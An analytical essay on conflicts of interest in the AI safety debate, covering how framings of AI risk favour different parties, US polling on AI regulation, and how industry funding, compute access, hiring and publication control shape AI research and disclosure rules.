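# Conflicts of interest in the AI safety debate and who gains from how the risks are described

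## What a conflict of interest is and who has a stake in AI risk

The debate on AI risk is about the harm that artificial intelligence may do and how companies and governments should respond. Some participants worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others put present harms first, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, job loss and harm to children. Still others think the worst outcome would be for the United States to fall behind China. Most people who know the technology well also have a stake in the outcome of the debate. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), sell the systems whose dangers they describe. Academics need grants and computing power, campaign groups need donations, and politicians need votes and campaign money.

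### What counts as a conflict

A common starting point is the definition in Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) applies this definition to research on language technology. A person has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf, and they have an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. The interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" with that tendency. The conflict exists whether or not the interest actually affects the person's judgment. For example, a researcher who holds shares in an AI company has a conflict from the day she starts to study its products, even if she publishes only damning results.

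People arguing about AI often overlook that a conflict of interest requires someone to be relying on a person or organization for impartial judgment. A lobbyist whom a chip company pays to oppose a bill has a stake but, in the strict sense, no conflict, because nobody relies on him for that. The same company's chief scientist has a conflict when a Senate committee asks her, as an expert, how dangerous the technology is. A frontier developer also has one when regulators rely on its tests of its own model for dangerous abilities.

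Medicine has well-developed terms for discussing conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, such as valid research or a patient's welfare, from secondary interests such as money, promotion or favours to friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but they do harm when people give them too much weight. It notes that even small gifts can have this effect without the recipient noticing. It also answers two common defences. Some people point to their record, but outsiders can hardly ever establish a motive. Others ask to have the work itself judged, but the people who depend on a judgment often cannot check it, or can do so only after the harm is done. Both answers also apply to AI. For example, a legislator cannot rerun a safety test on a model she has no access to.

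Rules on conflicts of interest mostly deal with money. The committee's reason is that financial interests are easier to count and compare than ambition or loyalty, so rules can treat them more fairly. It does not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition or loyalty does.

Scholars disagree on whether belief, career and friendship can create conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, accept friendship but reject belief and ambition. Their tests are whether the person could in principle get rid of the interest, as an investigator can with shares but not with her training, whether it pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and how far its influence spreads. They also warn that a very broad definition benefits some parties, and cite an analysis of US drug advisory committees in which every exclusion for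 an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry. *Understanding “interests”* (2025), a historical study of conflicts in medicine, takes the other side, pointing to growing evidence that non-financial conflicts also cause trouble. It sorts them into conflicts of belief, career, personal relations and status.

For AI, Bero and Grundy seem a little too generous when they argue that a wish for renown has no predictable direction, since a scientist can win fame on either side of a question. That is true of a student choosing a topic, but less true of a professor who has told audiences for ten years that AI will probably kill them, or that such talk is hype. Changing sides would damage either professor's reputation, so each has a predictable reason to keep the same position. Bero and Grundy's point about scale still holds, because a professor's pride biases only that professor's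 work, while a sponsor can bias a whole field.

An institution can have a conflict of interest even when no individual in it has taken money. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes the American Academy of Family Physicians, which expected about 42% of its 2006–2007 budget, $34 million of $80 million, to come from the pharmaceutical industry. To refuse all industry money, it would have had to raise members' dues by about $600, to about $1,000 a year. Such conflicts are hard to police because the officials who would review the arrangement run the organisation that depends on it. A university laboratory that depends on computing donated by a company is in much the same position, as is a charity that depends on one donor.

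### How a description of the danger favours some parties

To frame an issue is to select and stress some aspects of it so that one interpretation or remedy seems natural. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. What a speaker omits can matter as much as what they include. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the experimenters described the same programmes by deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies).

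People who describe AI as a coming catastrophe place the problem in future models, whose abilities may grow faster than the methods for controlling them. That view favours safety tests, licences and pauses. If the problem is present harm, it lies in products already on sale, and the obvious remedies are lawsuits, consumer protection and labour law. If the problem is competition from China, delay is the danger, so domestic regulation looks like part of the cause, and the remedies are subsidies, lighter rules and limits on chip exports. All three dangers could be real at once, so the choice of remedies depends largely on which danger legislators treat as the main one.

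Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic theory of it.

The table below shows what each party could gain or lose under each framing. The entries are inferences from how the parties earn money, standing or votes. They do not establish anyone's motive, and people grouped in the same row often disagree.

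| Party | Main danger: future catastrophe | Main danger: present harm | Main danger: falling behind China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Gain an image of power, a seat as advisers and perhaps protection from smaller rivals; lose heavily from a pause | Lose, since rules and lawsuits reach what they already sell | Gain lighter rules and state contracts; risk closer state control |
| Companies built on open-weight models (whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify) or on chips | Lose from limits on publishing models and on selling large numbers of chips | Mixed: courts may look first to whoever deployed the model, but its maker cannot recall it | Gain from support for domestic industry; lose from export controls |
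| Investors | Gain if they own a protected leader; lose if they back start-ups or if a pause delays revenue | Lose from damages and compliance costs | Gain from subsidies and faster building |
| Company researchers | Safety teams gain budget and standing; shareholding staff lose if growth slows | Gain work on product safety; risk their jobs if findings embarrass the employer | Gain pay and demand; lose freedom to publish |
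| Academics | Those who study loss of control gain grants and access; others lose attention | Those who study bias, labour or privacy gain | Gain public research money; lose Chinese colleagues and students |
| Donors | Those who fund work on catastrophe gain influence and vindication | Those who fund civil rights or child protection gain the same | Those who fund national-security work gain; other causes lose priority |
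| Campaigners | Groups that want a pause gain members and money | Unions, child-safety and civil-rights groups gain | Groups that oppose regulation gain; most others lose |
| Governments | Gain reasons for new powers and agencies; risk blame for lost growth | Gain credit for visible protection; pay for enforcement | Gain a case for military and industrial spending; lose room for agreement with Beijing |
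| The public | Gains safety if the danger is real; loses cheaper or earlier benefits if it is not | Gains redress; may stay exposed to rare disasters | Gains security if the rivalry is as serious as claimed; loses protection at home |

Frontier developers have the most mixed position in the table, and their public statements have shifted. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as saying that for citizens of liberal democracies it was "better for you to cheer on the success of OpenAI" than that of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft likewise argued that a slowdown would let China race ahead. By October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up,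 while President Trump resisted, citing Chinese competition. The companies had a commercial stake on both dates, so anyone who explains their statements by interest alone has to account for both positions.

### One claim, three policies

People can agree that advanced models may escape their makers' control and still have to choose among policies that benefit quite different groups.

Under licensing, a company would need a government permit to train or release a model above some threshold. Established companies gain if the paperwork costs everyone about the same, because they can spread the cost over more revenue. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or check safety practices, gain customers. Start-ups lose, as do developers of open-weight models, who can't guarantee to a regulator how people will use a model after downloading it. Much depends on where the threshold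 is set. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that wants much tighter control of technology companies, told Vox that OpenAI's calls for regulation always included a qualifier that exempted everything it already had on the market. She has her own position to defend, but anyone can check her claim against the text of a bill.

Liability would instead let companies build what they liked and make them pay for the damage. People injured by AI systems, including today's products, would gain, and so would their lawyers. Companies with large assets would lose, since they are the ones worth suing, while a small developer risks little more than bankruptcy. Liability is a limited remedy for loss of control, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A frontier developer that sincerely fears losing control of a model therefore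 has both a legitimate safety reason and a financial reason to prefer licensing to liability.

A pause would forbid training beyond a set level for some time. Competitors just below that level could catch up with the leaders, and a foreign developer outside the agreement would gain the most. Workers in exposed jobs would gain time. Chip makers would lose orders, and investors who had paid for future growth would lose money. Some patients might wait longer for a drug that faster AI research would have found. Among the leading companies, one with strong sales from its present models would suffer less than one that badly needs its next model.

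These gains and losses are relevant to how a speaker gets from the claim that models can escape control to a proposed remedy, and the speaker's interest is often easier to see there than in the warning. They have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with much at stake often beats a large one with more at stake in total. Suppose a group would gain V from a policy that costs C to obtain, and one member would receive a fraction F of that gain. That member has reason to pay the whole cost alone only if F × V is greater than C. Each member would rather let another pay, since everyone benefits either way. F may still be large enough for someone to act in a small group, but it almost never is in a group of millions.

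The public can have more at stake in a rule than AI companies do, even though each person has far less reason to act. In an invented example, a rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and save 250 million adults $8 each, or $2 billion in total. A company that spends $20 million on lobbying comes out ahead if this cuts the chance of the rule by more than ten percentage points. For most people, an hour of their time is worth more than $8, so they would lose by spending it on a letter to a member of Congress, even if the letter were certain to work.

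Olson argued that large groups do organise when membership brings some private benefit or when someone can compel people to join. A rich donor can also pay the whole cost on behalf of people who cannot organise, including future generations. But a handful of donors is itself a small group with strong views, and it decides which version of the public's interest is represented. The same argument applies to people harmed by regulation. If a badly designed rule raised prices slightly for everyone, the people paying more would be just as scattered and as unlikely to speak up.

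The Los Angeles Times quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, on self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### What the public says it wants

The polls agree closely on how Americans see the pace of AI. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In late September the AP-NORC Center put a similar question to 2,140 adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter were content with the pace. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of them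 also said too quickly.

Majorities also want more regulation, although their size depends on how the question is worded. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October 2026. In it, 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI daily. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator's respondents still ranked AI below inflation and the economy, which fits Olson's picture of a preference that is widely but not strongly held.

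Some of the most lopsided poll results come from questions that pair an appealing option with a less appealing one. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May wanted regulation to put protecting public interests first, while 19% wanted it to put promoting innovation first. Few people will reject an option described as protecting public interests. The 2025 Axios Harris poll question was similarly slanted. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% preferred that companies get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors.

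Polls about competing with China on AI show how much wording can affect the answers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken a week earlier, in which most people thought the US must develop AI faster than China while also wanting development to slow down. Politicians could quote these polls accurately to support opposite policies.

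The dangers people fear most are mainly the nearer ones. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 in which 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs and 54% that it will increase economic inequality. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, a large share for such an outcome. A year earlier, Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that 71% of 4,446 adults were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". The two job figures do not show that fear has fallen, because people can be concerned about a risk without considering it high.

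Pollsters sometimes build the framing into the answers. *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, by Rowland, reports an April 2025 survey of 2,527 registered voters whose answer choices combined beliefs about AI with a policy position. One third chose the statement that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate it. Another 31% chose the statement that AI will eliminate many jobs but is no threat to humanity, and needs federal regulation. The headline figure of 64% for regulation is the sum of the two. No option fit a voter who mainly feared fraud or surveillance, or one who feared for humanity but distrusted federal agencies.

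Such distrust is common. Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or no confidence in companies. The USC survey found the reverse order when it asked about data centres, with 71% not trusting big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest and 59% saying the same of the national government. The surveys differ in both subject and answer scale, so neither result settles whom Americans trust less. Navigator Research's respondents put the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry, which makes the label "independent" valuable to anyone who can claim it.

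AI companies have a reason besides sales to care about public trust. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a national US survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted government more favoured regulation. This is a correlation, and people's trust may result from their political views.

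Public opinion also differs from the public interest, meaning what would in fact serve people, including those too young to be polled. Entman notes that if three ways of framing an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, nothing in the numbers identifies the true opinion. People can also misjudge losses they are never billed for. David Byler, whose firm ran the April 2025 survey, told Rowland that someone in a normal job sees only benefits in regulating AI because they see no loss from it. That explains the answers well, but it doesn't show that there is no loss. Opponents of regulation tell voters that they underrate what AI will bring them, while campaigners for regulation tend to quote the polls as if they measured the public interest. Different pollsters, using different wordings, have found that people want slower development and firmer rules, and that finding is hard to dismiss. The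 same polls are much weaker evidence for any particular licence, liability rule or pause, because hardly any of them asked people to weigh one against its drawbacks.

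## How company money and employment shape AI research

Many of the independent experts most trusted by Navigator Research's respondents depend on AI companies for some of their work. A company may pay for their projects, lend them computing power, give them access to its models or employ them part-time, and it often hires their students. Companies also decide what their own researchers may publish. These arrangements affect which questions researchers can safely ask, though few require them to reach a particular conclusion.

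### Where a researcher depends on a company

Grants are the most familiar tie between companies and academics. A company announces a topic, academics send in proposals, and the company picks the ones it likes. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022), an article from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives privacy as an example. A company may define privacy quite differently from a consumer group, and it can fund the proposals that fit its own definition. An academic who wants to ask whether the company should collect the data at all will probably spend months on a proposal that gets rejected. If she already has a grant and publishes something unwelcome, she risks losing its renewal, and with it the pay of the students who work on it. Grants from philanthropists create the same kind of dependence.

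*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. These scientists can afford more staff and more studies, so they publish more, win promotion and end up judging other people's papers. This can move the field towards the company's view even if every scientist is honest and nobody changes their mind.

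Some professors also hold a company post. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examines the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto whose faculty has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Governments provide most of its money and industry about a third. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the institute has stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, but add that the funding may not be the reason. A professor who also works for a company and asks an unwelcome question risks losing her company salary, as well as colleagues and equipment that her university cannot replace.

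Many experiments on large models need more computing power than a university can buy. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. It also cites a count in which industry produced 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on the free versions of commercial systems, and can lose an experiment halfway through because the provider can restrict, slow down or withdraw these versions at any time. Public computing centres, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, remove this risk for those who get time on them.

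Company data are harder for a critic to replace than a grant, because often only the company has them. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT and where its safeguards fail, while an academic can at best test the product from outside. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies typically give academic partners narrow access and require them to get approval before publishing. Open-weight models help in part, but their weights don't show how millions of people use a product.

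Companies also sponsor the conferences where computer scientists publish much of their work. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) recorded 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies at leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Of the 172 conferences studied, 168 had a corporate sponsor at some point, and fewer than a fifth of the companies accounted for 80% of the sponsorships. Sponsors get advertising, private meeting rooms and lists of attendees who are looking for work. Princeton CITP counted 34 benefits for a company that gave $50,000 or more to a 2021 conference on human–computer interaction.

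That is evidence that companies are present, but it is little evidence that they influence the programme. In a comment on the Princeton article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that it offered no evidence of control. He said the conferences he had been involved with could survive without company money, because they paid their core costs from registration fees and spent the company money on extras such as student travel. Individual researchers, other than students who need travel grants, risk little at this step.

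Hiring probably matters more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an analysis in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Doctoral students know they may soon apply to the companies they write about, and their supervisors want them to get good jobs. A student who becomes known for exposing a company's failures may miss out on a well-paid job. It is hard to find out how often this happens because employers don't have to explain why they passed over a candidate. Dietterich suggests that the influence may run the other way, because companies have hired so many professors that people with academic habits may now set the companies' research agenda.

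Company managers can stop an employee's paper from being published, and an employee who persists can perhaps lose their job. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval for anything they publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told researchers to "strike a positive tone" and, on certain topics, to consult the policy and public relations teams first.

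The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. She and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google refused them. Google ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work, but the paper was not published until 2021. On either account, a company whose products depended on language models decided whether its own experts could publish a paper about the dangers of such models.

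Companies can also discourage a study before anyone starts it. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who use Meta's virtual-reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

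### The tobacco comparison and the 84%

Abdalla and Abdalla compare these ties to the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, after a widely read article linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to work closely with those who protect public health. They set up a body to fund independent scientists, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The lawyers who often controlled the money rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous and preferred projects that looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

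Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar sequence in technology. Public opinion of technology companies soured in the later 2010s, and the companies began to fund centres and programmes on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies set out to distort research. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits opened their files, and no lawsuit had opened the files of technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its damage is harder to trace than a death from cancer. They kept the comparison with tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, which they hoped would make academics look harder at their own funding. The comparison is framing in Entman's sense, and it encourages readers to assume an intent that Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove.

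As a remedy, Mohamed Abdalla and his co-author suggested separating AI ethics from computer science, as universities separate bioethics from medicine, according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Abdalla told Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, that the paper had split opinion. He interned at Google in 2017 and began to become disillusioned with the company there, so he too has a tie to a large technology company under the paper's broadest measure.

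Other writers often repeat the figure that measure produced. Princeton CITP gives it as "84% of CS professors receive at least some industry funding", which is wrong in several ways. Abdalla and Abdalla studied only research professors of computer science at four elite universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley), and they warn against generalising to other institutions. They identified 267 professors but found enough published information to classify only 148, of whom 125 (84%) had a tie. A tie could be a doctoral fellowship, a consulting job or an internship at any point in the professor's life. When they counted only grants and awards from these companies, 77 of the 149 professors they could classify (52%) had ever won one.

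The true share of professors with any tie could be anywhere from 47%, if none of the 119 unclassified professors had one, to 91%, if all of them did. Among professors who had written on the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 who could be classified had a tie, but another 16 could not be classified. Ties were clearly common at these universities, but these figures don't establish an exact percentage for the profession.

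### What the counts of papers measure

Later studies count papers, which are easier to collect than career histories. Bosten and Kleinberg identified industry authors on 58,687 papers about language technology by looking for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" in the printed affiliations. At least one industry author appeared on 27.65% of the papers from 2000 to 2024, and on more than a third in 2024. Only 2.68% were written entirely by industry authors, so nine in ten papers with an industry author were joint work with people outside industry. Papers at the most prestigious conferences were more likely to have an industry author. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of these conferences, and 18% at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg offer two explanations for this difference, the quality of the work and the companies' preference for well-known venues.

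Gnewuch and Ruas measured industry funding instead of employment and found a much lower figure. Among 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share whose authors thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers. The two studies do not contradict each other. Company employees have little reason to thank their employer for a grant, so a paper written entirely at Google can be counted as unfunded, while Bosten and Kleinberg's method counts a paper as an industry paper if a doctoral student lists a summer employer.

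Gnewuch and Ruas also report that industry-funded research is insular, because its authors cite other industry-funded papers more than everyone else does. The difference is only about two percentage points, and authors with public funding or none favour their own group more strongly. The gap in citations received is larger. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit money and 10 for papers that named no funder. Some of this reflects useful tools, such as Meta's software library PyTorch. Funding also explains only a small share of the variation between papers, less than 2%. The paper gives 13.3% because it uses the correlation of 0.133 without squaring it.

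These numbers don't measure bias, because an author's affiliation can establish a conflict of interest but not whether the conflict changed a result. Industrial selection makes bias even harder to infer. If companies choose people who already agree with them, those people would have written much the same papers without the money, and comparing funded with unfunded authors mostly shows whom the companies chose. A better test, suggested by Bosten and Kleinberg, is to compare the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Even if their conclusions stayed the same, the companies could still have shifted the field by deciding who could afford to remain in it.

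Research on social media provides firmer evidence that researchers' ties to companies correlate with what they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the company support, measured in years. Ties were unusually common in papers on people who share misinformation and rare in papers on how platforms work and how content spreads through them. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer research that looks for fault in their users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that the money changed what anyone studied, and some scientists may have sought out a company because their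 experiments needed its data.

The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the study by Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted these into eight topics. The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing before release. Universities produced most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products already in use, because only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation. The share was 6% for university papers.

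Both percentages cover all papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety. They come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would have missed any relevant paper that used other words. The table gives the counts by Strauss and colleagues, who credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. The percentages are calculated from their totals of 3,578 academic and 1,527 company papers.

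| Topic | Academic papers | Share of all academic papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (false statements, coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses (advertising, hiring) | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
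| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, almost the same on persuasion, flattery and addiction, and twice as much on errors. Commercial motives could explain the whole pattern, since errors drive customers away while misinformation mostly hurts other people. But some of the gap would exist anyway because universities have medical schools and politics departments, and eight company papers on misinformation in five years are too few to support a firm conclusion. Companies also devoted 16% of their output to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. The case that they neglect harm to users is therefore weaker than the 4% figure alone suggests. None of these figures include findings that companies kept private.

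### Whether medicine's funding effect carries over

The funding effect is the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to reach conclusions that favour it. The best evidence for it comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, compared drug and device studies with and without company sponsors. Sponsored studies had favourable results about 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. Standard measures of study quality did not account for the difference. Bosten and Kleinberg also cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

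A study can be well run and still favour its sponsor, because researchers make many choices that no quality check will catch. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, company researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in ten. In a study of the 2020 US election, on which Meta worked with academics, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. This was above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have met the well-being study's threshold. The example doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes,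 but it shows how an honest choice of threshold can make benefits easier to find than harms.

The funding effect can carry over to AI safety only if the sponsor clearly prefers one result. A drug maker wants a trial to show that its drug works. A frontier developer's preference is less obvious when a test shows that its model can deceive people or break into computers, because the result may alarm regulators but also advertises a powerful product. The developer's preference is much clearer in studies of whether a chatbot harms teenagers or discriminates against job applicants, so the medical evidence is a better guide to those studies.

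The sponsor would also need some control over the study's design or publication. Companies have that control over their own staff and over academics who depend on their data, but much less over a university that receives an unrestricted gift. Finally, the result would have to be hard for outsiders to check. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on an open-weight model, but a company can change or withdraw a closed one. Medical researchers register many trials in advance, so reviewers can look for those that were never published. AI companies' internal safety tests have no comparable public register.

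Measuring the effect directly would require comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies of the same question. The counts of AI papers above compare only topics, authors and citations. Until someone compares conclusions, experience in medicine, tobacco and nutrition is reason enough to expect some bias in company research on harms from products on sale. That experience also justifies caution about company research on catastrophe, but it doesn't indicate which way the bias would run.

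### Whether academic careers reward criticism

Critics of AI companies can be suspected of bias too. Academics need publications and a reputation, and few of them can train a frontier model, whereas criticising one takes little computing power. Journalists quote critics, and some foundations pay for their work. A scholar of algorithmic harm who found that a new system did little damage would have less to write about. On this view, a university department's findings can be as predictable as a company laboratory's. Companies have also used this argument. Google once dismissed critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Oracle had funded it and stood to gain from harm to Google. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google thereby accepted their premise that a funder's interests are a reason to doubt the work.

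Some evidence fits the claim. Universities produce most of the work on ethics and bias, where the findings tend to be unflattering. Criticism can also make a young scholar known. Abdalla was a doctoral student when the press covered his tobacco comparison and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, interviewed him about it. After leaving Google, Gebru founded a research institute that promises to be free from the influence of large technology companies. Three foundations funded the work of Strauss and colleagues, who recommend that companies give outside researchers access to their records. Researchers like them would benefit from that access.

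The measured rewards mostly favor work with industry ties. Industry-funded AI papers collect more citations. In the social media study, papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones in journals, the news and policy documents. Scientists with six or more papers in those journals almost always had a tie. These figures group work by its ties rather than its conclusions, so a critical paper with a Meta co-author counts as tied. Even so, they make it seem unlikely that keeping a distance from companies is the surest way to an academic career.

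Several people who work on AI safety and ethics, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI (2026)*, doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One also suspected "some prejudice" in the AI safety community against work from traditional academia. An academic critic's work may therefore get more attention in some fields than in others.

Bero and Grundy's point about a sponsor's wider reach favours the academics. But if a field's journals, funders and hiring committees all preferred bad news about AI, they would select for critics much as companies select for sympathetic researchers, even if nobody planned it. A useful test would be to check whether scholars of AI bias publish studies that find no bias as readily as studies that find it.

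### Disclosure rules and their limits

The usual remedy for these interests is to declare them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now has a fairly broad rule, the *Funding Transparency Statement*. It requires authors whose papers are accepted to list any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including donated computing power, data and programming help. They must also declare other financial relationships from that period that could seem to influence the paper, such as part-time jobs, sabbaticals, lecture fees and paid travel. The examples do not mention shares, which may be the largest financial interest of someone who has worked at a start-up.

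Authors add this information only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper because, as NeurIPS explained in an earlier statement, reviewers must not know who wrote the papers they judge. Reviewers therefore cannot take the funding into account, though readers later learn about it. To handle reviewers' own conflicts of interest, NeurIPS (2026) asks everyone involved, in its *Main Track Handbook*, to register their affiliations from the past three years, including one-day-a-week consulting, and it hides a submission from reviewers who share an affiliation with an author. This prevents Google employees from reviewing their colleagues' work, but it does not by itself stop them from reviewing a university paper that criticises a Google product.

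Disclosure rules are looser elsewhere. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, did not require authors to make a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in 2025. They proposed adding a checkbox at submission. Declarations can also be incomplete. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosable ties behind 42% of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests. Some of the authors may have thought that an old joint paper with a company employee did not count. Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the study's papers that had an academic editor, and none of those ties appeared in print.

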